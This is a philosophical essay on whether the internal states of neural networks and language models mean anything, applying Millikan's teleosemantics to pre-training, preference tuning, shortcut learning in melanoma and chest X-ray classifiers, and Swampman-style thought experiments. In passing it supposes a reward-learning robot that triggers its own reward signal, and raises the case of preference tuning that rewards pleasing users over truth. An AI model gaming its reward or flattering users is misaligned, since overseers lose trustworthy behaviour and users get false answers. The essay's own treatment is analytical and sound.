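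Othello is the example that best supports the argument from pre-training, but in one respect it is the least like ordinary facts, such as the location of Paris. The position on the board follows from the rules and the list of moves. A sceptic can therefore say that the network tracks a complicated property of the text, which we find easiest to describe by mentioning a board. The location of Paris doesn't follow from any text.

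*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (ICML 2026) argues that language models have serious and neglected trouble meeting the condition about selection, and that the activations and features of a pre-trained model represent co-occurrence statistics (which words appear together) rather than the world. For f, this agrees with what Millikan's conditions seem to imply. For g, the content would have to be a large pattern of co-occurrence linking "Paris" with "France", "French", "euros" and so on. This content fits g's history as well as the fact about Paris does, but it is so long that we could hardly state it without mentioning France. Whether that matters depends on how much we want contents to help us explain what a model does. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, treats language models as things that evolve, and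 also contrasts tracking the world with tracking only the distinctions that help prediction.

Pre-training can also enable a model to learn new tasks from its prompt. If we give it "Rome: Italy, Madrid: Spain, Paris:", it is likely to answer "France", although nobody trained it on this list. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite evidence that networks of this type can learn to do something like gradient descent while they process a prompt, without changing their weights. They suggest that the examples set a goal for the model, which can concern the world. In one experiment, models learned from a few examples to match colour words with points in a numerical colour space, such as "cyan" with [0, 100, 100].

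Derived functions suit this case well. If pre-training gave the model a mechanism for fitting its answers to examples in the prompt, the examples are the adaptor, and the activations that lead to "France" inherit the function of continuing the list correctly. But the examples are also text, and the mechanism's function would be to fit them even if they were false, as in "Rome: Spain, Madrid: Italy". It can pass on a function that is about the world only if the prompt is already connected to the world, for instance because the user wants to know where Paris is.

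### What human raters add

After pre-training a language model, a company that wants a chatbot usually trains it on sample instructions with good responses. The next step is preference tuning, in which people compare two responses to the same question and choose the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network learns from these choices to predict which responses people will prefer, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the second network scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the second network and directly raises the probability of the preferred response. Both methods also keep the model from moving too far from its original behaviour.

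Suppose pre-training has left w at 2.2, so that the odds of "France" against "Belgium" are 9 to 1. We ask raters which answer is more truthful, and nine in ten choose "France". DPO training, with its adjustable constant set to 1, converges once it has multiplied the model's odds by the raters' odds. The new odds are 81 to 1, a probability of about 0.99, and w has risen to about 4.4.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this kind of training can give inner states functions that involve the world. The raters are supposed to choose the truer answer, and which answer is truer depends on where Paris is. If training selects a state because it helps the model satisfy this standard, the state has the function of carrying information about Paris, even if the model still makes mistakes. They also think the standards of helpfulness and harmlessness involve the world. For example, directions to Brussels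 don't help someone who wants to travel to Paris.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that fine-tuning does redirect a model's representations, but towards human beliefs, as people express them in texts and in their judgments of outputs. The calculation above seems to support this, because it uses the raters' odds and not the location of Paris. If nine raters in ten had wrongly preferred "Belgium", the odds would have become even and w would have gone to 0, although Paris would still have been in France.

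But suppose a factory adjusts its new thermometers until they agree with an old one. If the old thermometer reads a degree too high, the new ones will too. We would say the new ones are wrong about the temperature, not right about the old thermometer. They are for measuring temperature because the factory wanted them for that, and it used the old thermometer only to calibrate them.

Millikan's account of derived functions explains this answer, and it can also explain the case of the raters. We can treat the developer's fine-tuning procedure as the producer and the new value of w as its product. The procedure has the function of raising w (F1) and, by doing so, giving users true answers (F2). Telling the truth about Paris comes after the raters' choices in the series, so w inherits that function even if some of the raters were wrong. The part of the network that uses f then performs its functions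 in the Normal way only if Paris is in France, which is what is required for f to have that content.

The reply works only if the developer wanted true answers. If the raters picked the answer they liked better, because the company wanted a popular product, the series of functions might end at pleasing the user. Coelho Mollo and Millière restrict their claim to domains in which preference tuning emphasized accuracy. The reply also makes the content depend on the developer's purpose as well as the raters' choices. A theory that bases functions only on what made a difference to training would need another way to choose between "Paris is in France" and "the raters believe that Paris is in France", because the facts and the raters' beliefs agreed in nearly every comparison.

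In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) thinks it would be odd if fine-tuning were what gave a model content, since it adds relatively little to the model's abilities. Most of what impresses us about language models comes from pre-training. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that whether a system is impressive and whether it is meaningful are separate questions. Some very simple organisms have states with content, and a complex system could produce impressive outputs without having any such states.

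They are right about that, but a narrower version of the worry remains. Fine-tuning uses far fewer examples than pre-training, and perhaps none of them concerns Paris. In a summary of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that states which help the model give true answers persist through fine-tuning because of the information they carry. But plain gradient descent doesn't eliminate the other states. If no comparison affects w, it stays at 2.2, and the weight of any useless pattern that no comparison affects also stays unchanged. The argument is therefore strongest for states that fine-tuning adjusted. To extend it to the rest, we would have to show that training adjusted something more general, such as how the model uses its information about cities to answer questions, and that f is part of it.

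### Whether the match does any work

Researchers often report that a model's inner states mirror some part of the world, and Williams describes several such findings. In one, researchers compared the activations that colour words produced in three language models with a standard map of how colours look to people, and found a modest but significant match. In another, researchers used a linear probe to read places and dates off a model's activations. Activations for an event tended to lie between those for earlier and later events along a certain direction.

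The relation in these cases is a structural correspondence, which means that inner states can be paired with outer things so that relations among the states preserve relations among the things. London, Paris and Madrid, for example, lie at about 51.5, 48.9 and 40.4 degrees north. If a model's activations for the three cities have the values 5, 4 and 1 along some direction, those values put the cities in the right order from north to south, with Paris closer to London than to Madrid.

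Williams argues, as Shea does about bees, that a system represents something only if it exploits a correspondence with that thing in a way that explains its success at some task. Williams takes the details from Lee and Calder, who require that the outcome of the task depend on a part of the system that resembles the relevant things, and that success depend on how close the resemblance is. Rats seem to meet both requirements. Some cells in a rat's brain are each active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. On some models of how rats find their way, the brain uses the connections between these cells as a map to work out the shortest route, so a distorted map would lead the rat astray.

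We can look for the same thing in the direction for latitude. If the model answers questions about which of two cities is further north, changing the value for Paris from 4 to 0 should make it place Madrid north of Paris. If its answers don't change, the value may correspond to latitude without affecting those answers.

Even if they do change, a correspondence with one structure may be an artefact of a correspondence with another. Cities that are close together tend to appear in the same texts, so the model's map could be a map of which names occur together, which happens to resemble the map of Europe. Williams's main problem is that language models of this kind take in and produce text, so all their tasks seem to be tasks with text, and the relevant things would then be words. Williams still considers it a real empirical possibility that such models represent the world.

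What directly explains the model's success depends on how we describe its task. If the task is to predict the next token, the pattern of names explains success directly, and the map of Europe explains it only by explaining the pattern. If the task is to tell people which city is further north, the map of Europe explains success directly. Both descriptions fit the same outputs. One way to choose between them is to ask what the model is for, but then we have to supplement Williams's condition with a theory of functions.

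Giving a language model images as well as text would not necessarily make its inner states about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss a model that learned to match pictures with captions, and doubt that this training gives its states any function beyond the matching. They also discuss a robot in which a language model breaks instructions down into steps that a separate system carries out. The robot's successes and failures never change the language model, so having a body adds nothing to what the model's states mean. Some newer models train on images, language and movement together, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think this training does select inner states for helping to bring about results in the world.

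Suppose a company trained a model to book train journeys and scored it on whether the travellers reached the Eiffel Tower. The actual location of Paris would then directly affect the score. If every writer and rater were wrong about that location, a model that had learned their mistake would lose points until its weights changed. The training itself would then separate "Paris is in France" from "people believe that Paris is in France", which would no longer differ only in imaginary cases.

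Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, proposes a related test: a system understands language only if we can causally explain how it works by appeal to the meanings of its states. According to Titus, models trained on word statistics don't plausibly pass. Their text looks meaningful because they place words in ways that correlate with how people use them meaningfully, but the models "do not themselves function to represent or produce meaningful text". Titus thinks this applies to ChatGPT too, because its fine-tuning does not plausibly change its inner workings in the way the test requires.

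In the Paris example, Titus would ask whether the answer "France" is better explained by where Paris is or by which words go together. Behaviour alone is a poor guide, because any difference in meaning that affects what people write also leaves a statistical trace. If "France" becomes less likely when we change the prompt to "Paris is not in", the model could be responding to the meaning of "not" or to how texts containing "not" usually continue. Titus therefore finds it more promising to test a network's internal causal structure, but doesn't think one such study of the language model BERT provided strong evidence of understanding. *The Concept of Representation in ML* treats research on internal mechanisms as essential, because a state's content depends on how later parts of the system use it.

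Titus's argument is about how a model works now, whereas a proper function depends on history. Even if the best explanation of the model's current answer mentions only statistics, training might still have shaped f for telling people the truth about Paris. The content of f could then be about the city, although the model would not understand the city in Titus's sense. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this combination. They claim that models have states with content, but explicitly do not claim that models understand anything.

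*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a system can have abilities relevant to the world, at least in the case of understanding, without having states directed at the world. A model might then understand "Paris is in France" even though its states represent only what people believe. If this is right, a model's good answers to geography questions don't show that it represents Paris.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that the contents of a model's states might not match human concepts at all. The rewards and corrections that shaped f were very different from those a child receives when learning about Paris. Perhaps f tracks something like "the continuation that a careful European reader would accept", for which we have no word. The fact that our three candidates were easy to state in English is no reason to think one of them must be correct.

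### The words that come out

If a model prints "Paris is in France", the printed sentence could be about Paris even if no state inside the model is. A photocopy of a geography book can likewise contain a sentence about Paris, although nothing in the photocopier represents a city.

Grindrod recommends asking about linguistic meaning instead of mental content, and applies Millikan's theory of language to models' output. On her theory, ordinary English statements have the function of giving hearers true beliefs. A model's sentence seems to qualify as a reproduction of such statements, because it resembles sentences in the training texts and would have been different if those sentences had been different. If so, the model's sentence "Paris is in France" has the direct proper function of giving readers the true belief that Paris is in France, whatever f is for.

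Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reach a similar conclusion from a different theory, which holds that a name refers to something because a chain of use leads back to it. Most of us know almost nothing about the mathematician Peano, but we can use his name to refer to him because we got it from people who got it from others. A model that picks up "Paris" from human texts may join that name's chain in the same way, without needing an accurate internal picture of the city.

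On this view, even the octopus's messages would be about coconuts, since it copied its signals from people who used them to talk about coconuts. Bender and Koller might reply that the octopus doesn't intend to communicate anything. But a parrot that repeats "The house is on fire" without intending to communicate anything still produces a meaningful English sentence, and a visitor might learn something from it if the parrot has just heard somebody shout it.

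Coelho Mollo and Millière explain the meaning of outputs in the opposite order. They argue that if a model's inner states are about the world and help cause an output, this connects the output to the world too. A sentence could have meaning in both ways, but the two explanations give different results when the inner states are only about text. The sentence would still be about Paris on Grindrod's approach, but the argument from inner states would give it no such meaning.

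The difference also affects what we count as a mistake. Suppose a base model, with no fine-tuning, is continuing the text of a hoax website and prints "Paris is in Belgium", which is how the site's text continues. The sentence is false, but the internal state behind it is true if that state means only that "Belgium" is likely to come next.

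## When a unit relies on a shortcut, is it failing or doing its job?

A language model that continues a hoax can print a false sentence without any false state inside it. A medical network might likewise give a wrong diagnosis without any false internal state. It may have learned to detect something that merely accompanies the disease in its training images, such as a doctor's mark on the skin. Researchers call this shortcut learning, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes as a discrepancy between the strategy people intended a system to learn and the one it learned.

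### Ink, rulers and chest drains

Doctors sometimes mark the skin around a suspicious mole with violet surgical ink. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) examined how the ink affects a network that detects melanoma. The network had European approval as a medical device and had been trained on more than 120,000 images. In 2018, the researchers tested it on photographs of 130 moles with and without ink, and then on versions cropped to leave the ink out.

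| Photographs | Melanomas caught, out of 23 | Harmless moles flagged as melanoma, out of 107 |
|---|---|---|
| unmarked | 22 | 17 |
| marked | 23 | 58 |
| cropped | 23 | 3 |

The network correctly classified 84.1 per cent of harmless moles in photographs without ink, but only 45.8 per cent in photographs with ink. Cropped photographs produced fewer false alarms than the uncropped ones without ink, so other things around the moles had probably caused false alarms too.

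Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink may have been especially common in the melanoma images used for training. Their experiment can't establish this, because they tested only the finished network. Training may instead have fitted part of the network to the blue-white veil, a genuine sign of melanoma, and violet ink may look enough like a veil to activate the same part. Both explanations could produce the same false alarms, but only on the first would any part of the network have the function of responding to ink.

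Other melanoma networks may contain both kinds of part. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that one such network had components for the blue-white veil and others for rulers, plasters and red skin. Rulers counted slightly toward a melanoma classification, while plasters and red skin counted strongly against it.

X-rays of collapsed lungs raise a similar problem, because many of the patients already have a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) points out that when a feature like this correlates with the disease label, a classifier has no reason not to rely on it. One earlier network scored 0.940 on patients with drains and 0.770 on patients without. (The score is the chance that the network ranks a random patient who has the disease above a random patient who doesn't.)

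In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812, in a network trained on both images and medical reports. They attached 17 linear probes at different depths, and the probes' confidence about different groups of patients diverged only in the later layers. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that confidence also rises late in networks trained on X-rays with a small planted cue.

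This is weak evidence of a shortcut, though, because the largest difference was between sick and healthy patients, which we would expect in any network that detects the disease. The drain labels are also unreliable. The labels for healthy patients came from another network, and three of the five images that Pedersen and colleagues checked by eye showed a drain that was not labeled.

### What training had to go on

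A small example shows why training can favour a shortcut. Imagine a network with one unit that is at 1 when there is ink in the photograph, and another that is at 1 when the mole has an irregular border, which is a genuine sign of melanoma. The training set has 100 photographs:

| Photograph | Melanomas | Harmless moles | Probability of melanoma after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ink, irregular border | 36 | 1 | 0.97 |
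| ink, regular border | 9 | 4 | 0.69 |
| no ink, irregular border | 4 | 9 | 0.31 |
| no ink, regular border | 1 | 36 | 0.03 |

Both outgoing weights start at 0, so at first the network gives every photograph a probability of 0.5. The average slope of the loss is −0.20 for the ink unit's weight and −0.15 for the border unit's weight, so the first step strengthens the ink unit's connection by a third more than the border unit's. If training continues until the loss stops falling, the weights settle at about 4.4 for ink and 2.8 for the border.

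With a cut-off of 0.5, the network's answer then always follows the ink, and it is correct for 90 of the 100 photographs. If it used only the border, it would be correct for 80. Nothing in the training set counts against using the ink.

### Two verdicts on one false alarm

Now a doctor marks a harmless mole with a regular border. The ink unit goes to 1, the probability goes to 0.69, and the network gives a false alarm.

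The ink unit has failed at the designer's purpose, because it is in the network to help detect melanoma and it caused a mistake. But it has done its job if we go by what reduced the loss, since training fitted it to raise the score whenever there is ink.

The verdict of failure can express more than the designer's disappointment. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* describes rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, which surprised researchers because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were in fact smelling the paint. Nothing in the rats had failed, because confirming researchers' expectations isn't a function of a rat's brain. Detecting melanoma, however, is one of the melanoma network's proper functions, because somebody made the network to do that.

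The second verdict also needs qualifying. After training, the unit still has the functions of raising the score for marked moles and, by doing that, helping the network diagnose correctly. It no longer has the job of reducing the loss on the training photographs. When a marked mole is harmless, the unit performs the first function, which prevents it from performing the second. Similarly, the heart of someone with a cut artery keeps pumping blood, and the person loses more blood as a result.

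A unit that relies on a shortcut can be both failing and doing its job, because it can fail at one function in a series while performing another. This holds only if fitting the training labels is a step towards what the designer wanted, and sometimes it isn't.

### When the purposes really conflict

On Millikan's account, a lie has two conflicting functions, one from the speaker's purpose and one from the history of the words. Suppose a shopkeeper falsely tells a customer that the shop next door is closed. If the customer goes away, the sentence has served the shopkeeper's purpose but failed in its public function of giving hearers true beliefs.

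Such conflicts can be accidental. A tourist who wants salt may ask a waiter for soap, having confused two words in a phrase book. Her utterance is for getting salt, because that is why she produced it, but the word she used is for getting soap.

A training program is like the word in the phrase book. If people have copied the program because it fits networks to whatever labels they supply, then fitting networks to those labels is its function, regardless of what any particular designer wants. The designer uses the program for their own purpose, and may choose labels that don't suit that purpose.

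For example, a hospital might want a network that finds collapsed lungs nobody has noticed. The hospital labels every X-ray of a collapsed lung as positive, including those of patients who already have a drain. Training fits a unit to respond to drains, and the network correctly reports a collapsed lung in most of these patients. The unit succeeds by the labels, but even these correct answers don't help the hospital, because somebody must have noticed the collapsed lung before putting in the drain. Unlike the ink unit, this unit can do everything the labels reward and still not do what the designer wanted.

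The example of lying also suggests that something can have a real purpose that doesn't determine what it means. The shopkeeper's statement is false however well it serves the shopkeeper. On Millikan's view, something represents a fact because of how it performs its functions, not because of which functions it has. The shopkeeper's words mean that the shop is closed because past statements of this kind helped their hearers when the shop really was closed.

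The drain unit's activity more plausibly means "there is a collapsed lung" than "there is a collapsed lung that nobody has noticed", even though the hospital wanted to find unnoticed ones. In training, raising the score gave the right answer whenever there was a collapsed lung, whether or not anyone had noticed it. On that reading, when the unit responds to a patient who has a collapsed lung and a drain, it represents the patient correctly but doesn't serve the hospital's purpose.

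### Is the false alarm a misrepresentation?

The ink unit's false alarm is different because the network's answer is wrong. The output is supposed to indicate whether the mole is a melanoma, so it misrepresents the mole. Whether the ink unit also misrepresents the mole depends on what the unit's activity means.

If the meaning of the activity depends on what must be present for the output to diagnose correctly, the activity means "melanoma" and is false of a harmless mole, which fits the verdict that the unit has failed. If the meaning depends on what the unit responds to, as in Karen Neander's theory, the activity means "ink" and is true. Garson and Papineau describe the same difference in the rat that learns to eat red things. Suppose the rat finds something red but inedible. On the orthodox view, the connection that makes the rat eat misrepresents the thing as edible. On Neander's view,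 the connection correctly registers something red.

| Photograph | Ink unit | Meaning "melanoma" at 1, "no melanoma" at 0 | Meaning "ink" at 1, "no ink" at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| marked melanoma | 1 | true | true |
| marked harmless mole | 1 | false | true |
| harmless mole next to a violet plaster | 1 | false | false |
| unmarked melanoma | 0 | false | true |

The network gives the wrong answer in the last three cases. On the first interpretation, the ink unit misrepresents the mole in all three. On the second, it misrepresents only the plaster, so the other two wrong answers come from a correct representation.

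If the ink unit is right and the output is wrong, the mistake may be in the unit's outgoing weight. Garson and Papineau say that when a dog learns to expect food after a bell, we can view the new connection in its brain as representing that food will follow the bell. In the same way, the weight could represent that marked moles are usually melanomas. This was true of the training photographs, where 45 of the 50 marked moles were melanomas, but it would be false in a clinic where doctors marked every mole.

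### Hijacked rewards

Nicotine and alcohol can strengthen connections in the brain by releasing dopamine when nothing rewarding has happened. Garson and Papineau argue that this creates a second, "rogue" selection mechanism, which favours any connection that leads to dopamine. On their view, a connection that makes someone seek alcohol has the function of producing that behaviour, but doesn't derive this function from the normal learning system. They add that the rogue mechanism is in a sense always present, but nobody notices it because it usually favours the same behaviour as the normal system.

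This looks a lot like shortcut learning. Gradient descent always follows the loss, and in most cases whatever reduces the loss also helps to detect the disease. We notice the difference only when something reduces the loss without helping to detect the disease.

Roloff thinks the drinker's connections still have derived functions, because the most basic Normal explanation mentions the dopamine but not what caused it. This doesn't rule out rogue functions, since a connection could have both kinds. It would then perform its function of getting alcohol but might fail to perform its function of bringing real rewards.

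In machine learning, mislabelled data are the closest parallel to the drugs. Suppose a clerk records the five harmless marked moles as melanomas. The update rule responds to these labels exactly as it responds to correct ones, and increases the ink unit's weight further. The source of the error signal is abnormal, just as the source of the dopamine is abnormal in the drinker. By Roloff's reasoning, the ink unit still has the function of helping to detect melanoma, although the wrong labels have made it worse at this.

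Real image datasets contain mistakes of this kind. Pedersen and colleagues found a skull X-ray labelled with lung diseases. If most of the labels were random, it would be less clear that training still roughly fitted its Normal explanation. But the update rule would still be working as usual, just as someone who has been told only lies still forms beliefs, so Roloff's argument seems to apply.

The parallel is imperfect because drinking produces the dopamine that strengthens the tendency to drink, whereas a classifier can't make a clerk enter more wrong labels. A robot that learned from rewards and found a way to trigger its own reward signal would be a better match. Plain gradient descent also doesn't keep some connections by eliminating others, so it has no clear counterpart to the rogue function, which depends on outlasting rivals.

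There is no hijacking when the labels are correct, as they were in the original ink example: the 45 marked lesions labeled as melanomas were melanomas. This case is more like that of the rat that learned to eat red things because they were food, and later finds a red thing that isn't food.

The drug case doesn't help with a badly chosen loss either, because nobody chose what releases dopamine in the brain. Suppose it costs too much to test every mole in a laboratory, so the designer trains the network to predict which moles a doctor cut out. If doctors mark moles with ink before cutting them out, ink is excellent evidence that a mole was cut out. The error signal comes from the source the designer chose, and every step of training goes as usual. The mistake was in the choice, as it was when the tourist asked for soap.

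With these labels, the ink unit's activity might mean "a doctor would cut this out". That could be true of a harmless mole even if the network displays "melanoma", which is false.

### Broken, badly placed or unwanted

When a unit contributes to a wrong answer, the cause may be damage, unusual conditions or a function that nobody wanted. Roloff uses "malfunction" only for the first of these. The melanoma network could have any of the three problems:

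| Problem | Example | Does the unit respond as training fitted it to? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| broken unit | a memory fault keeps the border unit at 0 | no | restore the unit from a saved copy |
| sound unit in abNormal conditions | the photograph is too blurred to show the border | yes | take a sharper photograph |
| sound unit with an unwanted function | the ink unit raises the score for a marked mole | yes | train the network differently |

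The ink unit could also go in the second row. Its past successes depended on ink being correlated with melanoma, which is no longer true in the clinic where doctors mark every mole. To decide between the rows, we can ask whether the designer would be satisfied if the old conditions returned. Sharp photographs would make the border unit useful again. If ink were again correlated with melanoma, the ink unit would be accurate, but it would mostly flag moles that doctors already suspected.

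The remedies don't all reduce a network's reliance on a shortcut. Winkler and colleagues recommend avoiding ink in photographs intended for such networks, which prevents false alarms but leaves the network as likely as before to respond to ink. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* compares removing the components that respond to misleading features with retraining the network on altered images. Both improved performance on clean images, but only retraining significantly reduced the influence of the misleading features.

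A shortcut may rarely depend on a single unit. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) added a handwritten digit to the corner of each picture in a training set, chosen so that it nearly always indicated what the picture showed. They trained networks in which some groups of layers learned from these pictures while the others learned from pictures with random digits. No single group accounted for all the extra errors that the misleading digits caused.

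Tsoy and Konstantinov also studied misleading backgrounds in photographs of birds, and a misleading correlation between sex and hair colour in photographs of faces. Across these experiments, earlier layers mostly contributed by encoding the misleading feature, and later layers by losing information about the features that mattered.

This loss of information doesn't fit any row of the table. If the melanoma network relied on ink so much that it never developed a border unit, it would miss an unmarked melanoma with an irregular border. The ink unit would be at 0, correctly, since there is no ink, and there would be no border unit to be broken or badly placed.

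## Does meaning depend on how the weights arose and on who made them?

Our verdicts on the melanoma network's ink unit depended partly on which labels trained the network and what its designer wanted, but nothing in the finished network shows either. Someone could object that this history should not matter. Two networks with the same weights give the same answers, so it is hard to see why only one of them should mean anything. Someone could also accept that history matters but object that, if a network gets its purpose from its designers, any meaning it has may really be theirs.

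### A phone made by lightning

Millikan raises a hard case for her own theory. Suppose that molecules moving at random come together beside you and form an exact double of you. On her definition, the double's heart is not for pumping blood, its eyes are not for finding its way about, and it has no purpose in scratching an itch. This is because the double was not copied from you, and nothing with a function produced it.

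Davidson's Swampman, a double created by lightning, raises the same problem for thoughts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* points out that his inner states would have the same causal organization as ours but no history of evolution or successful use. If content depends on such a history, Swampman looks at a horse and says "horse" without thinking about horses.

Suppose lightning strikes the swamp again and leaves behind a phone with a camera, a screen and the mushroom network. When mud makes a plain red mushroom look spotted, the phone displays "harmless", just as a ranger's phone would. This display is a mistake on the ranger's phone but not, by Millikan's standard, on the lightning phone, because nothing about the lightning phone determines what it was supposed to display. She says that the double "falls under no norms", so none of its parts could be defective.

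The lightning phone's weights could do an entirely different job, even though it flags mushrooms so well that it seems odd to deny that this is what it is for. A staircase light often has two switches and is on when exactly one of them is up. If x1 and x2 stand for the switches and y for the light, the mushroom network's formulas give the right answer every time. We think of mushrooms only because we know where the weights came from in the original story.

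The forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* considers a view on which a thing might have meaning because its structure looks optimized, even if no process optimized it. A structure looks optimized in this sense if we can predict a lot about it by supposing that it serves a purpose. This is true of Swampman, a duplicate of a person formed by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. But if we count him as having thoughts for this reason, we may also have to say that drifting gas means something when its particles happen to spell "1+1=2". The post treats actual and apparent optimization as the basis for two acceptable notions of meaning and doesn't try to show that one is correct.

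James Diacoumis, commenting on the post, suggests that a state has content if one mechanism produces it and another uses it in the right way, whatever their history. He means this to include Swampman, who has such mechanisms, but exclude the gas, which doesn't. The activation in the lightning phone would also have content, since h2 produces it and the output unit uses it. But Diacoumis admits that without a history there may be several candidates for what the state is supposed to serve, as with the switches and the mushrooms.

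### Copied, hand-set and imitated weights

Real networks get their weights in several ways. What follows applies Millikan's two clauses to these cases, none of which she discusses.

The h2 on each ranger's phone can have a direct function because the park copied the network for its correct flags. Suppose instead that a backup program copies the mushroom network along with every other file on a disc. The clause about copying gives this h2 no function, because it isn't there as a result of the original cancelling anything. The clause about producers probably does give it one, because a backup program has the function of making files that can replace the ones it copied. If the original h2 was for cancelling the double count, its replacement has to cancel it too.

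The copied h2 would still have the function of cancelling if a fault in the disc changed its outgoing weight from −2 to 0. It couldn't cancel anything, but it would be a defective canceller because the backup program made it in roughly the usual way. If lightning had produced a phone with the same 0, that phone would flag red spotted mushrooms as poisonous, but no part of it would be defective.

If an engineer sets the weights by hand, h2 gets its function from the engineer's intention. This is the easiest case for giving h2 a specific function, because the engineer has the cancelling in mind and we don't need to ask whether an update rule can pass on a purpose. The unit has this function even if it has never performed it. Suppose the engineer types −1 by mistake, so that the network has never treated a red spotted mushroom as harmless. Then h2 is still a canceller, though it hasn't worked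 yet. Millikan mentions a similar case, in which Christopher Robin says that the brake he made for a train is very good but hasn't worked yet. She thinks the joke is that he calls it very good, not that he calls it a brake.

The third case is a network that learns to imitate another. Engineers often train a "student" network to give the same answers as a "teacher", for instance because the student is smaller. Suppose the teacher is a mushroom network whose h2 has an outgoing weight of −1.8, so that it outputs 0.2 for a red spotted mushroom when it should output 0. The student could learn to match it exactly with these units:

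- a = max(0, x1 − 0.8·x2)
- b = max(0, x2 − x1)
- y = a + b

The student's answers reproduce the teacher's in Millikan's loose sense. If the engineers chose this teacher because its flags were more accurate than its rivals', the student's flagging could have a direct function. But no unit in the student copies h2 or cancels anything. The teacher's error comes from an h2 that subtracts too little, while the student's comes from a unit that spots don't quite switch off. So the student's units must get their functions from their own training, where the adaptor includes the teacher's answers. By that standard, the 0.2 is a success because it matches the teacher's answer, though it is still a slight failure at flagging mushrooms, if that is why the engineers wanted a student.

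Engineers can also train a student to match the teacher's hidden activations. A unit in the student might then have to be active whenever h2 is. That unit would come closer to being a copy of h2, because its activity would have differed if h2's had.

| How the weights arose | Clause about copying | Clause about producers | Specific function of h2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| lightning | does not apply | does not apply | none |
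| copied because the original flagged well | applies | not needed | cancelling |
| copied by a routine backup | does not apply | applies through the backup program | cancelling, if the original had this function |
| set by hand | does not apply | applies through the engineer's intention | cancelling |
| trained to match a teacher's answers | applies at most to the answers | applies through the training program | the student may have no such unit |

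In the first four rows the weights can be the same, so no measurement of the finished networks would tell them apart. The park could copy the lightning phone's weights after that network beat several rivals in tests. The copies would then have a direct function that the original lacks.

### What does the history explain?

One objection to these results is that history is irrelevant to what a network does now. We can calculate every activation and every answer from the weights and the input. The ranger's phone and the lightning phone display the same words for the same mushrooms, so a property that only one phone has can't be what makes it display those words. A commenter on *Teleosemantics & Swampman* remarks that a thing's actual history is only one way to explain it.

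Millikan answers the example of the double by saying that her definition is meant to work like "water is H2O". We might mistake the double's heart for something with a purpose, just as people can mistake fool's gold for gold without misunderstanding the word "gold". A part well suited to a job usually has the matching function, but she treats its suitability only as a sign of that function, as turning litmus paper red is a sign of acidity. The post reports that David Papineau also makes the comparison with water and argues that the theory only has to account for what actually exists.

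Millikan adds that nothing remotely as complex as your double has ever existed without the right kind of history. This is true of brains, and no doubt of large language models, but it isn't obviously true of very small networks. Together, h1, h2 and the output unit have nine weights and biases. If a computer stores each in four bits, a random setting of those 36 bits matches all nine about once in 69 billion tries, or about once every 19 hours at a million tries a second. So useful weights in a small network are less reliable evidence of a history that gave them functions. Millikan allows for such exceptions, because litmus paper might turn red in some strange circumstances without changing what acidity is.

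(If somebody ran the random settings in order to find a network that worked, and kept the successful one, chance would no longer be the whole story. The post makes a similar suggestion about the words in the gas, which we would find only by searching through a vast amount of space and time for them.)

The comparison with water deals with the accidental double better than with the complaint about causes. Being H2O is a present fact about water that helps explain how water behaves today. But the training of h2 is over and affects today's answers only through the weights, which the lightning phone also has.

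History does explain why h2's outgoing weight is −2. Millikan thinks that when we discover what a thing is for, we learn a straightforward historical explanation of why it is as it is. For the ranger's phone, this explanation includes the false alarms that training removed, while only the lightning explains the weight in the lightning phone.

She also argues that accounts based on present powers implicitly depend on history. A mouse is disposed to run from a cat, but not if it is under water or has just swallowed cyanide, so we say that it runs away under normal conditions. Millikan concludes that to explain what these are, we have to mention the conditions in which mice have lived in the past, especially those in which their dispositions helped them to survive. Normal conditions can't be the ones that mice are usually in, because if we threw every mouse but one into outer space, the normal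 behaviour of the remaining mouse would, by that definition, be to explode. They also can't be the best conditions for mice, because those would include a world without cats.

The same is true of h2, which cancels the double count if the battery is charged, the lens is clean and the chip is not too hot. Someone who doesn't want to appeal to history could list these conditions and use them to predict what the phone will display. The list would not explain why a muddy mushroom counts as a source of error while a clean one doesn't. On Millikan's theory, we need the phone's history to say that a display of "harmless" is wrong, though not to explain why it appeared.

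On Nicholas Shea's view, Swampman's states could gain content through feedback, so content still depends on history, but not on so much of it. The forum post reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Swampman's brain would soon start improving his thoughts as he looked around, whereas the words in the gas would fall apart at once.

Suppose the lightning phone also contains a training program, and rangers tell it when a mushroom was wrongly flagged. If heat disturbs h2's outgoing weight and the rangers' corrections restore it, on Shea's view h2's activity could begin to represent something. On Roloff's reading of Millikan, it couldn't if lightning also produced the training program, because the program would have no function to pass on. If an engineer installed the program, its corrections could give the weight a derived function, and Shea and Millikan would no longer disagree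 about this phone.

### Is the meaning only borrowed?

Even people who accept that history matters may think that a network's history gives it the wrong kind of meaning. *Intentionality* (Allen, 2001) summarises John Searle's version of this objection. Searle holds that human mental states are intrinsically about things because they always involve understanding. A computer running a program could pass for a person in conversation without understanding anything, he argues, so saying that its states are about something is at best a metaphor, which depends on the thoughts of the people who use it. Philosophers call this derived intentionality, where "intentionality" means being about something.

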